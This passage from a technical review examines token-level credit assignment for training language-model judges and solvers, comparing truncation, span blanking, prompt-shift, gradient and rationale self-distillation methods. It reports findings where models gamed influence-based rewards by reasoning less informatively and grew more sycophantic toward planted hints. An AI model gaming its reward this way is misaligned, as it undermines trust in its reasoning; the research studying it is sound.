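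This seems to contradict DenoiseRL, where training on correct prefixes gave an average of 36.6%, three points below ordinary GRPO. The difference is probably due to the difficulty of the problems. When a model almost never solves a problem, giving it half of a correct solution produces some successes to learn from, but when it often solves the problem, the same help makes every rollout succeed, so the advantages are all zero. For the same reason, sound prefixes in a judge's training mixture would often have no effect. They would start to matter once the judge began reversing sound reasoning and needed correcting.

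Setlur and colleagues also prove that if the prefixes come from correct solutions that an optimal model could itself write, any model that does best on the original and prefixed problems together also does best on the originals, because one model can get full reward on both. The theorem does not cover wrong prefixes. With those, a model with limited capacity may have to trade one kind of accuracy for another, as the recovery table suggests.

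PrefixRL's way of finding good prefixes would not work for a pairwise judge, because the judge can easily guess the correct verdict. A developer would have to select traces by the quality of their reasons, for instance by comparing those reasons with the ones human annotators gave.

### No credit for the prefix itself

None of these methods directly makes the planted error less likely, because they leave the prefix out of the update. *Reflective Recovery* excludes the prefix from its imitation loss because crediting the whole trace after a recovery would also reinforce the mistake. Training on planted text can also be unstable, because it is often text the judge would rarely write. When Setlur and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on whole solutions of this kind, correcting for how unlikely they were, the updates became much noisier.

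The usual remedy is to mix in ordinary rollouts, where the judge makes its own errors and is penalized for them. But successful recovery training weakens that penalty. In the loan example, the misreading's credit was −0.55. If recovery training raises the prefix value after the misreading from 0.30 to 0.75, the credit becomes −0.10, and training discourages the error much less.

That may be acceptable if it nearly always catches the error later, but the extra checking can add many tokens. During training, DenoiseRL's responses averaged 1,843 tokens, compared with 974 for GRPO. Longer responses are not inevitable, since RECAP's were about as long as DAPO's.

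Training on the continuation can also change how a model begins. In one experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on prefixed versions of a single problem, and many of the prefixes mentioned a particular theorem. The model gradually stopped using that theorem after the prefixes and adopted another that it had used less than 2% of the time. The same change appeared near the start of its solutions to the problem without a prefix, which it had never trained on. A judge that learns to withdraw false claims about B might likewise become less likely to make them, but the evidence comes from mathematics, with prefixes taken from correct solutions.

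## Measuring each token's effect without new rollouts

Cutting and resampling a trace takes a lot of compute because the judge has to generate every continuation one token at a time. Scoring existing text takes much less, because a language model can compute the probability it would have assigned to each token in a single forward pass. A developer can therefore change part of the trace or its context and measure how the token probabilities change, without generating new text.

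For a judge, the most useful number is usually the probability of the verdict, which the model computes exactly, so it has no sampling noise. AdaGuard, for instance, samples the verdict without reasoning only once, and using its probability instead would remove the noise from that single sample.

### Cutting the trace short

The simplest change is to cut the trace before some step and force an answer there. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use this score for models that answer questions:

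truncation score of step i = log P(answer | full trace) − log P(answer | steps 1 to i − 1)

The answer is the one the model gave, whether or not it was correct. A low score means that the text before the cut had already determined the answer. If even the first step has a low score, the answer was determined before the model wrote any reasoning. A high score reflects the combined effect of step i and everything after it, so subtracting the next step's score isolates the effect of step i.

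For Qwen3-8B, truncation scores averaged 3.47 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which means that at a typical cut the answer had only about 3% of its final probability. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores averaged 0.15, so the answer had about 86% of its final probability. A pairwise judge's scores will probably be closer to those on StrategyQA, because if the judge starts at 50% and ends nearly certain, its score is at most about 0.69.

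Training on outcomes alone can make the reasoning trace matter less to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They forced the model to answer at every point in its reasoning and compared those answers with its final one. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell during training for 19 of the 40 kinds. Where it ended up very low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. If a judge's verdict is also settled early in its trace, dividing the reward more finely within that trace can't help much.

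The probability of a correct forced verdict can differ from the prefix value, which is the probability of a correct verdict if the judge continues reasoning. Suppose a judge writes "I'll work out the total repayment first". If forced to decide there, it may still have a 50% chance of being right, even though it is now likely to reach the right verdict if it continues. Truncation therefore gives this preparatory step no credit. Truncation can also give credit to a step that adds little to the prefix value. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined steps after which the probability of the answer jumped, and found that a model continuing from just before the jump could often reach the same answer.

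### Blanking out one span

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, remove one span at a time and leave the rest of the trace in place. They also work with mathematics problems, not judges. A pattern-matching program picks out up to ten spans in each solution, such as equations and sentences. It overwrites one span with padding tokens, which are meaningless fillers, and keeps the length the same. The span's importance is then:

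importance = log P(answer | full trace) − log P(answer | trace with the span overwritten)

The program rescales these scores within each solution so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then sets:

weight = 0.5 + 3.5 × rescaled importance

This weight multiplies the advantage of every token in the span. Tokens outside the spans keep a weight of 1, and tokens in the final answer get 1.5.

Khandoga and colleagues compared this rule with uniform credit, random weights, and an inverted rule that gives important spans the least weight. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over three training runs:

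| Model | Uniform | Important spans get more | Random | Important spans get less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The gains are small, and only the one for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant at the end of training. But the rule ranked first and its inverse last for all three models. Larger updates alone don't explain the gains, because the random weights average 2.25 and so also enlarge the updates, yet they did worse than the rule. The extra scoring increased training time by 32% to 74%. The method didn't help on programming problems, where its best score was 53.7%, compared with 54.2% for uniform credit.

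The scores can be odd. In one of the paper's examples, a solver works out that a diner can eat 28 of the dishes at a buffet. The line that calculates 28 has the lowest importance in the solution, 102, while the opening phrase "Break down the problem step by step" scores 387. The rule would give the calculation a weight of 0.5 and the phrase about 1.9.

Khandoga and colleagues attribute the low score to the last subtraction being mechanical. A simpler explanation is that the next line repeats the answer, so the model can still copy it. The opening phrase contains no information about the problem, so its score suggests that a run of padding disrupts the model regardless of what it replaces. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that models don't see such gaps in pretraining. The size of the scores is also hard to believe. Taken literally, a drop of 500 makes a short number e^500 times less likely,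 and 10.9% of spans had larger drops. The scores are probably safer to use as a ranking.

Repetition is likely to be a bigger problem in judges' traces. Suppose a judge finds two serious errors in B, either of which would be enough to choose A. Blanking out one leaves the other to support the verdict, so both look unimportant. If the judge then writes "overall, A is more accurate", that summary can support the verdict even if both errors are blanked out. Swaroop and colleagues measured a similar effect by replacing a step with an irrelevant fact and keeping all the later steps. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, this lowered the answer's log-probability by only 0.43 on average, far less than truncation did.

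Letting the model rewrite the later steps avoids this, but it requires new samples, and the model may repair the damage. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) leave the text unchanged. They train a copy of the model to be less likely to write a given step, then measure how much this changes its confidence in the answer, given only the text before that step. Each step needs its own training run, so they did this for 1,000 solutions and trained a second model to predict the results. The predictions helped to shorten mathematical solutions by up to 62% without lowering average accuracy. But the score measures only the size of the change, not whether it was for the better.

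### Telling the model how it did

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, leave the whole trace intact and change the prompt. Their method, CSCR (Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation), scores each token of a mathematical solution three times: with the original prompt, with a note that the solution is correct and brilliant, and with a note that it is wrong and terrible. The shift under each note is:

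shift = log P(token | prompt with the note) − log P(token | original prompt)

Among tokens that moved noticeably under both the praising and the condemning note, between 91% and 96% moved in the same direction. If these shifts showed which tokens lead to correct answers, the two notes should have pushed tokens in opposite directions. The tokens that moved most were often words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical symbols barely moved. He and colleagues found the same pattern with several other pairs of notes, including a pair in which one note affirmed the correct answer and the other denied it.

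They concluded that a large shift mainly marks a token that is easy to replace with another, and they give such tokens less credit. A token's sensitivity, s, is the larger of its two shifts, ignoring their signs. Its weight is 1 if s is below 0.05, and otherwise:

weight = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − e^(−10(s − 0.05)))

A token with a sensitivity of 0.15 gets a weight of 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8. CSCR then divides each weight by the average weight in the trace, so the total credit stays the same.

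Across five sets of contest problems, this raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 53.7%, compared with 49.0% for GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 73.3%, versus 71.2% for GRPO. These gains are large for a rule that lowers the weight of fewer than one token in five, and by at most 20%. The smaller model also wrote longer solutions than it did under GRPO, which may explain some of its gain.

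### Why the rules look opposite

Khandoga and colleagues remove spans of the trace to measure how much each one affects the answer, and give more credit to tokens with a large effect. CSCR, the method from He and colleagues, instead measures how much a statement about the outcome affects each piece of the trace, and gives less credit to tokens with a large shift.

The two rules mostly give credit to the same tokens. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among Khandoga and colleagues' most important spans as among the least important. In CSCR, the digits and symbols in such calculations are the tokens that keep their full weight. Both rules shift credit from connecting phrases towards calculations, although CSCR shifts much less of it.

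It is harder to reconcile CSCR with Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, who put the correct answer in the prompt and generally give more credit to tokens with larger shifts. Their reasoning starts from Bayes' theorem, which links a token's probability to the prefix value:

log V(t) − log V(t−1) = log P(token t | success) − log P(token t)

Both probabilities also depend on the text before the token. "Success" means looking only at rollouts that end correctly. In the loan example, the sentence that misread B lowered the prefix value from 0.85 to 0.30. Among rollouts that continue from just before it, that sentence is therefore 0.30/0.85 = 0.35 times as common in the successful ones as in all of them, and 0.70/0.15 = 4.7 times as common in the failed ones.

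A shift can in principle reveal a token's credit without resampling. But true shifts for success and failure must have opposite signs, because a token's ordinary probability is a weighted average of its probabilities in the two cases. The many same-sign shifts in CSCR show that telling a model it succeeded is not a good substitute for looking at its successful rollouts. The note probably changes the style of the reasoning as well as its direction.

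Li, Miao and colleagues add up the shifts to keep a running estimate of the prefix value, V, and make each token's credit roughly V(1 − V) times its shift. This reduces the credit of tokens that come after the outcome is nearly settled. They also use the final outcome to set the sign of the credit. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest this is important. When they let the sign of the shift override the outcome for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, training collapsed within about 30 updates.

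OPPO beat GRPO and two related methods by up to 6.0 points on one mathematics contest, and its estimates of the prefix value were well calibrated at several positions in the solutions. This is some evidence that the shifts carry real information. But CSCR also beat GRPO by doing nearly the reverse, and in He and colleagues' own tests, mildly increasing the weight of sensitive tokens beat GRPO too. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that either rule has found the right tokens. A comparison with random weights, like Khandoga and colleagues', would help to show whether mildly uneven weights are enough to raise accuracy.

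For a judge, it's also less clear that connecting words deserve less credit. "However" may introduce the criticism that decides the verdict, and "Wait" may begin a correction. *CriPO* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, is more favorable to such words, suggesting that adjusting their credit can protect useful links between points.

*CoRT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write responses that meet a rubric, a list of criteria. It computes each token's log-probability with and without the rubric in the prompt, and the difference sets the token's share of the response's advantage. This takes one extra forward pass, and *CoRT* improved on ordinary GRPO by 4.4 points on average. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) applies a similar comparison to the turns of an AI agent.

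In these tests, the model being trained writes the response, but a developer could also score a judge's trace with and without its criteria. Comparing the scores would show which tokens depend on the criteria, but not whether the judge applied them correctly. Hong and colleagues make a related comparison for judges, measuring how the judge's uncertainty changes after it reads an annotator's feedback.

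### Gradients from the verdict

A backward pass can score every token at once. It calculates how a tiny change in each number inside the model would affect a chosen output. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, apply this to a judge that reads a response and a criterion, then writes "True" or "False". Before processing a token, a language model turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method takes the gradient of the decision's log-probability with respect to each embedding and multiplies the two:

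token score = gradient · embedding

The score estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. This estimate may be poor because it is linear and the change is large, and a zero embedding is no more natural than a run of padding. A softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and each token gets its share of the reward.

Grad2Reward assigns this credit to tokens in the judged response and trains the model that wrote it. The judge stays fixed and writes no reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 44.5 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, compared with 39.5 for GRPO.

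Another comparison in the paper appears to list the untrained model's scores as GRPO's on all four test sets. On HealthBench, it gives GRPO 32.2 instead of 39.5. This error makes two simpler versions of the method, which use only the size of the gradient, look much better than GRPO. They actually scored slightly lower than GRPO on HealthBench, at 38.7 and 38.0, and had mixed results on the other three sets. The method's gain therefore seems to depend on how it uses gradients, not just on assigning more detailed credit.

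To use this on a judge's own trace, a developer would feed in the request, the answers and the trace, then take the gradient at the verdict with respect to the trace's embeddings. Two changes seem necessary. The target should be the log-probability of the correct verdict minus that of the wrong one, since the judge's own verdict may be wrong. The method should also keep negative scores, because the softmax would give a positive share even to a sentence that pushed the judge toward the wrong verdict.

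The gradient also treats each later token as fixed, so it misses how an early observation leads the judge to write a later one. As with span removal, a closing summary could receive much of the credit for the analysis that produced it.

### When influence is not usefulness

A sentence can have a large influence on the verdict because it is wrong. Khandoga and colleagues point this out about their own method, and most of the spans they analyzed came from wrong solutions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes how much a step contributes to the correct answer from how much it contributes to the answer the model gave. When a pairwise judge is wrong, the two contributions have opposite signs, because anything that makes one verdict more likely makes the other less likely.

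Span weighting partly solves this problem. In the loan example, the judge wrongly chose B, and every token had an advantage of −1.11. Blanking out the misreading would make B less likely, so the misreading might get the highest weight and an advantage of −4.4. Blanking out the sound check of A's calculation would make B more likely, so the check might get the lowest weight and an advantage of −0.56. This is better than treating them equally, but training still discourages the sound check because positive weights can't change the sign of an advantage.

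Some useful steps have no influence in most traces. Suppose a judge rereads the answers before every verdict and finds a mistake one time in ten. In the other nine traces, blanking out the check changes nothing, so the check gets a low weight. Resampling from just before the check would account for the chance of catching a mistake, which is one reason to keep prefix values as the standard even though they take more compute.

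Rewarding influence directly is riskier than using it to divide a reward, because the model can change its reasoning to raise its influence score. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CRoS* with a 4-billion-parameter model. They gave correct puzzle solutions an extra reward based on one of several measures of influence. Two measures cut the trace, one inserts errors, and their own shuffles the steps. The table shows accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar puzzles, and how often the model followed misleading or irrelevant hints planted in the prompt, which is a form of sycophancy.

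| Additional reward | Familiar puzzles | Unfamiliar puzzles | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 41.8 | 13.9 |
| Cutting, whether the answer changes | 33.0 | 34.2 | 15.4 |
| Cutting, change in probability | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.1 |
| Inserting errors | 34.5 | 43.0 | 15.9 |
| Shuffling steps | 34.5 | 46.8 | 21.8 |

With either truncation reward, accuracy on familiar puzzles hardly changed, which fits an earlier finding by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, but accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles fell by almost eight points. The average trace shrank from 1,890 tokens to 350 or fewer, and a smaller share of its steps contained useful information. The model can earn the reward by reasoning less informatively, because if a trace contains little useful information until the end, cutting it anywhere changes the answer.

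The reward for inserted errors is more worrying for self-correction, because a model that notices an inserted error and keeps the right answer earns less, as if its reasoning had little influence. The share of traces with words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%. This is a crude measure of self-correction, but a fall is what we would expect from this incentive.

Shuffling avoids both problems because it keeps the content of every step. In a test with many more answers per puzzle, its lead over ordinary training was smaller (45.8% against 44.2%), while the truncation rewards still did about ten points worse than ordinary training. Shuffling also produced the most sycophancy. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is also more easily swayed by what the trace contains. Shuffling would also be a poor test of many judges' traces, because a list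 of separate strengths and flaws can support a verdict equally well in any order. A low score would therefore not mean that the verdict didn't depend on the list.

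## Using annotators' reasons to supervise single tokens

Token scores computed without annotators can show how much a sentence influenced the verdict, but not whether it was a good reason. People who label pairs of answers often write down why they preferred one, but an outcome reward doesn't use these explanations. Hong and colleagues use them to supervise every token of a judge's trace. Their training data comes from the public dataset HelpSteer3-Preference, and each label has a rationale of one or two sentences.

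### Choosing criteria and applying them

Hong and colleagues divide judging into two parts, first choosing and weighting the criteria and then applying them to the answers. In mathematics or programming, correctness is obviously the main criterion, so the verdict depends on how carefully the judge checks it. In more subjective tasks, a judge can check everything accurately and still reach the wrong verdict because it gave the most weight to the wrong criterion.

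Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast, and the annotator prefers A because it is short enough to memorise. The judge treats originality as the most important criterion, correctly rates B as more original and chooses B. An outcome reward shows that the verdict was wrong, but not that the annotator preferred A for its length.

GRPO can still teach the judge to consider length, but only if some rollouts try that criterion. Hong and colleagues point out that training on outcomes tends to make a model's output less varied, so the judge may consider fewer criteria as training goes on. The label also conveys at most one bit, whereas a rationale that picks out one of 20 equally likely criteria conveys about 4.3 bits.

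### A teacher that has read the rationale

The method is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model towards its own predictions made with extra information. The judge acts as the student. It reads the request and the two answers, then writes a trace and a verdict as usual. A copy of the judge acts as the teacher and reads the same prompt with the rationale added. The teacher writes nothing. At each position in the student's trace, it computes the probability of every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

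loss = average over positions of Σ P_student(v) × log [P_student(v) / P_teacher(v)]

The sum over every possible next token v is the reverse KL divergence. It is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, so the two differ mainly in whether their input includes the rationale. There is no reward for the verdict, so the label affects training only through the rationale, which usually makes clear which answer the annotator preferred.

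Hong and colleagues then measure how the rationale changes the teacher's uncertainty at each position:

entropy shift = entropy of the student's probabilities − entropy of the teacher's probabilities

Entropy is low when one token is nearly certain and high when several are plausible. Here are two invented positions where the judge is about to name its main criterion:

| | Clarity | Accuracy | Completeness | Entropy |
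|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position, student | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| First position, teacher | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Second position, student | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Second position, teacher | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.05 |

The divergence is about the same at both positions, 1.10 at the first and 1.15 at the second. But the rationale makes the teacher's prediction more certain at the first (a shift of +0.64), which the paper calls context sharpening, and less certain at the second (a shift of −0.66), which it calls context spreading.

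The method ranks the positions in each trace by entropy shift and leaves the 70% with the largest shifts out of the loss. In a typical trace, this mask would drop the first position and keep the second. This choice is surprising because the dropped positions include those where the teacher points most clearly to the annotator's criterion. Hong and colleagues argue that sharpening encourages the judge to memorise one wording of a criterion, while spreading keeps several suitable criteria available.

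### Where the divergence falls

Hong and colleagues analysed 102 traces, about 104,000 tokens, from a 30-billion-parameter judge. GPT-5.5 marked the passages where the judge named and defined its criteria. These passages made up 16.7% of the tokens but accounted for 44.4% of the divergence between student and teacher, about four times as much per token as the rest of the traces. The names of the criteria alone made up 0.4% of the tokens and accounted for 11.1% of the divergence.

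The supervision is therefore concentrated where the judge chooses its criteria, but a large divergence is not necessarily useful. A judge could name many different criteria at these points, so almost any change to the prompt might shift the probabilities there. In mathematical solutions, He and colleagues similarly found that the tokens most sensitive to a note in the prompt were often easy to replace. Repeating the measurement with a rationale from another example could show how much of the 44.4% depends on the rationale's content.

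Hong and colleagues also used swapped rationales to measure how closely the teacher's preferred criteria resembled the annotator's. At sharpening positions, the similarity was 0.713 with the right rationale and 0.647 with a swapped one. At spreading positions, it was 0.646 and 0.610. The differences are not large, but both are statistically significant, so the content of the rationale does affect the teacher's choice of criteria.

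The mask keeps a larger share of the signal than of the tokens. The 30% of positions with the largest shifts and the 30% with the smallest each carried 20 to 28 times as much divergence per token as the middle 40%. The positions the mask keeps therefore account for roughly 41% to 57% of the total divergence.

### Results

The experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. The baseline used a reward for the correct verdict and was trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench v2, two public benchmarks for judges.

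| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | RewardBench v2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Outcome reward | 81.92 | 70.35 | 76.14 |
| 4B | Self-distillation | 83.66 | 71.74 | 77.70 |
| 4B | Self-distillation with mask | 84.72 | 73.36 | 79.04 |
| 30B | Outcome reward | 85.78 | 74.83 | 80.31 |
| 30B | Self-distillation | 85.50 | 74.83 | 80.17 |
| 30B | Self-distillation with mask | 87.76 | 77.23 | 82.50 |

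For the larger judge, self-distillation without the mask was no better on average than the outcome reward, even though the teacher's input included a human explanation of every label. It gained 6.7 points on factuality, 6.3 on staying on topic and 2.7 on chat, but lost 6.0 points on RewardBench v2's mathematics questions, 5.1 on its safety questions and 3.1 on RM-Bench's programming questions.

This broadly fits the distinction between choosing criteria and applying them. Factuality fits least clearly, because it seems to depend on careful checking as much as mathematics does. Hong and colleagues count factuality as subjective because the judge has to put factual accuracy ahead of persuasive presentation.

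If each kind of training is better at a different part of judging, it makes sense to combine them. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) combines self-distillation from a reference rubric with rewards for the verdict and for judgments on individual criteria.

The mask raised the larger judge's average by 2.3 points. About a third of this gain came from questions about following precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 48.8%, a difference of 13 questions out of 160. For the smaller judge, 10 questions in the same category account for nearly half of the mask's gain. Hong and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is hard to say how much of either gain is luck.

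They also tested the larger judges on creative writing. Another model wrote eight responses to each of the benchmark's 250 creative-writing prompts, and a judge picked one through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winner with a reference response. The winner beat the reference on 139 prompts (55.6%) when the judge had trained on the outcome reward, 153 (61.2%) after self-distillation and 158 (63.2%) with the mask.

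Most of the improvement therefore came without the mask, which added only five wins. The paper gives no win rate for a randomly chosen response, so it isn't clear how much any judge helped. The test also involves no training against the judge, so it would not reveal a blind spot like the invented platform policies that Liu and colleagues found.

### Testing the mask

Hong and colleagues tested whether the direction of the entropy shift matters by trying other ways of keeping 30% of the positions. The table gives the average over both benchmarks.

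| Positions kept | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.70 | 80.17 |
| Lowest shift (the method) | 79.04 | 82.50 |
| Highest shift | 78.35 | 79.23 |
| Largest shift in either direction | 77.73 | 79.73 |
| Random | 77.80 | 79.55 |
| Student least certain | 77.53 | 79.57 |
| Teacher least certain | 77.50 | 78.61 |

For the larger judge, every alternative did worse than using all positions, so training on fewer tokens does not explain the gain. The smaller judge's results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because keeping the positions with the highest shift, which should encourage memorisation, still achieved about half of the method's gain. Small differences in this table mean little, because three of the control scores seem to come from versions of RewardBench v2 with 150 precise-instruction questions instead of 160.

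The mask's size also seems to matter a lot. The larger judge averaged 80.6 with 30% of positions masked, 80.7 with 50% and 82.5 with 70%. Masks above 70% were not tested and might work even better. But this comparison uses the same two benchmarks as the main results, so choosing the best setting from it could exaggerate the advantage.

Some direct evidence supports the proposed explanation. Across 900 test cases, the judge trained with the mask used between 4 and 26 more groups of similar criteria than the judge trained without it, depending on how strictly the researchers grouped them. A wider range of criteria doesn't establish that the judge chose the right ones. A count for the random mask would show whether any mask of this size has the same effect.

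### Extra information or better attribution

The outcome-reward judge learns only from labels, while the self-distilled judge also learns from rationales. Comparing the two therefore can't separate the benefit of the extra information from the benefit of applying it to particular tokens. Self-distillation also used half as many rollouts per example and a learning rate five times as high.

Comparing judges with and without the mask is cleaner, because both learn from the same rationales. The mask adds 2.3 points, which suggests that the choice of tokens the teacher supervises matters. But the comparison doesn't show that supervising individual tokens works better than turning the same rationales into one score for the whole trace.

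RationaleRM, a judge from Wang and colleagues in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, uses such a score. GPT-5 first split each human rationale in HelpSteer3 into separate points. During training, the judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and another model matches them to the human points, using each reason at most once. The reward is then:

reward = average precision of the reasons × outcome reward

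Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come near the top of the judge's list. Suppose the annotator made three points and the judge gives four reasons. If the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56. If the third and fourth match instead, it is (1/3 + 2/4)/3 = 0.28. A wrong verdict always gets 0. When Wang and colleagues dropped the outcome reward, the judge learned to give verdicts inconsistent with its own reasons.

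RationaleRM trains with ordinary GRPO, so it uses the extra information in the reward but doesn't assign credit more finely among the tokens. Its 30-billion-parameter judge reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% when trained on the outcome reward alone. The 14-billion-parameter judge reached 79.1%, compared with 70.0%.

The quality of the reasons changed even more. After training on outcomes alone, 62% of reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other, up from 18%. Adding the rationale score cut that share to almost zero.

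Here are the RM-Bench results for the 30-billion-parameter judges in both papers:

| Source | Training | Chat | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Outcome reward | 68.7 | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | RationaleRM | 74.9 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Hong and colleagues | Outcome reward | 74.1 | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| Hong and colleagues | Self-distillation with mask | 80.5 | 80.1 | 87.8 |

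RationaleRM gained 2.2 points over its own baseline, and self-distillation with the mask gained 2.0. On chat, where choosing criteria should matter most, the gains were 6.2 and 6.5. The comparison is rough because the papers used different prompts, versions of the data and training settings, but it suggests that extra information could explain most of the advantage over an outcome reward.

Later results for this kind of reward are less impressive. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared RationaleRM's reward with an outcome reward on seven benchmarks. A 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 65.86 with RationaleRM's reward and 65.93 with the outcome reward, and a 12-billion-parameter judge averaged 66.60 and 67.44. But RationaleRM's reward needs human critiques, so it could use only the 12,000 training pairs that had them, while the outcome reward used all 60,000. The critiques may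 have made up for the smaller amount of data.

In their own method, Li and colleagues train a model on the 12,000 critiques to list key points for any pair, then reward correct verdicts more when the trace covers those points. Every token in a trace still gets the same advantage. The two judges averaged 69.22 and 70.32, about three points more than with the outcome reward. When they used the key points only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the larger judge's average fell to 67.4, no better than with the outcome reward. Information about reasons may therefore need to cover much of the training data to help, as it did for Hong and colleagues.

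More information does not always improve the judge. Hong and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 write a detailed rubric for each example, nearly eight times as long as the human rationale. With rubrics in place of rationales, the 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 75.6 without the mask, slightly lower than with the outcome reward, and 77.7 with the mask. The rubrics may have included many criteria that had little to do with the annotator's preference.

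### Controls that would separate them

The most useful control would keep the model, training pairs, rationales and teacher the same, but give each trace a single score:

trace score = Σ [log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)]

The sum runs over the tokens the student wrote. GRPO would then use this score as the reward. If this judge also averaged about 82.5, the rationales would explain the gain without finer attribution. If it stayed near 80.3 even with more rollouts to reduce noise, that would be good evidence for supervising individual tokens. Training with RationaleRM's reward in the same setup would be a useful second comparison.

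Training a judge with swapped rationales would test whether the teacher needs the right information at all. Leaving the rationale out would not test this, because the teacher and student would then be almost identical and the student would have almost nothing to learn.

Experiments with models that solve mathematics problems, not judges, show why this control matters. In this setting, the teacher normally reads a worked solution to the problem. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave it a solution to a different problem instead. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.5% on the 2024 AIME contest before training, 45.0% after training with matching solutions and 55.8% after training with mismatched ones.

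In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, one fixed example with an error in its solution still helped as context, but physics examples lowered accuracy below the untrained model's. A worked solution may improve the teacher's general approach to mathematics whether or not it is relevant to the problem. Similarly, any short human rationale might make a judge acting as teacher more concrete and critical.

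In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) also found that the right information added little for a small mathematics model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the teacher's prompt contained no solution and by 3.1 when it contained a polished one. The teacher wrote no reasoning of its own, but it scored the student's direct answers with its reasoning mode on, so its probabilities differed from the student's even without a solution. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the rationale is almost the only difference between the teacher and the student.

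*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares ways of using the same information to train judges that check an answer against several criteria at once. In self-distillation, the teacher sees one criterion at a time, so the method needs no annotators. Before training, a 14-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict on a criterion 76.8% of the time when it saw that criterion alone and when it saw all of them together, on a set of scientific questions. Self-distillation, which supervises individual tokens, raised this to 90.0%, while training the judge to imitate its own one-at-a-time evaluations raised it to 90.9%. Token-level supervision was therefore no better for consistency, although it changed the judge's one-at-a-time verdicts less. These figures do not measure whether the verdicts were correct.

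### Does the teacher favor better traces?

A developer can check before training whether the teacher's scores correlate with correct verdicts. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on models that solve problems in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*. They averaged the token scores over each solution and measured how often a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one. On contest mathematics, this happened 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the scores to training gave accuracies of 24% to 34%, compared with 64.2% for the outcome reward alone. On biology questions, with a different model and method, correct solutions scored higher 81% to 92% of the time, and training worked well.

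For a judge, this check should leave out the verdict. The teacher's rationale usually reveals which answer won, so the teacher would give the right verdict a high score even after a poor trace. A closing summary could cause the same problem. A fairer test would use only the part of the trace before the judge first states a preference.

A teacher that is given the right answer may also be less likely to reconsider its reasoning. In the mathematics experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the informed teacher gave words such as "wait", "but" and "check" lower probability, on average, than the student did. A teacher that is given the reason A is better may likewise assign lower probability to rereading the answers, even though a judge without that rationale may need to reread them. But when Zhang and colleagues weakened the supervision on words like "wait", the model's use of them barely changed.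 Hong and colleagues did not test how self-distillation affects rechecking, and they left judges that reason at length to future work.

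## Whether judges correct their own verdicts

A judge that reconsiders a verdict can make a wrong one right or a right one wrong. Measuring self-correction therefore takes two rates:

repair rate = wrong first verdicts that the judge makes right / all wrong first verdicts

spoil rate = right first verdicts that the judge makes wrong / all right first verdicts

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls them the recovery rate and the harm rate, and shows how they combine:

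final accuracy = first accuracy + (1 − first accuracy) × repair rate − first accuracy × spoil rate

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time at first, then corrects 30% of its errors and spoils 10% of its correct verdicts. It gains 0.30 × 0.30 = 9 points and loses 0.70 × 0.10 = 7 points, so it ends at 72%. If it spoiled more than 0.09/0.70 = 12.9% of its correct verdicts, its accuracy would fall. A more accurate judge has fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts to spoil, so with the same two rates, one that starts at 90% would fall to 84%.

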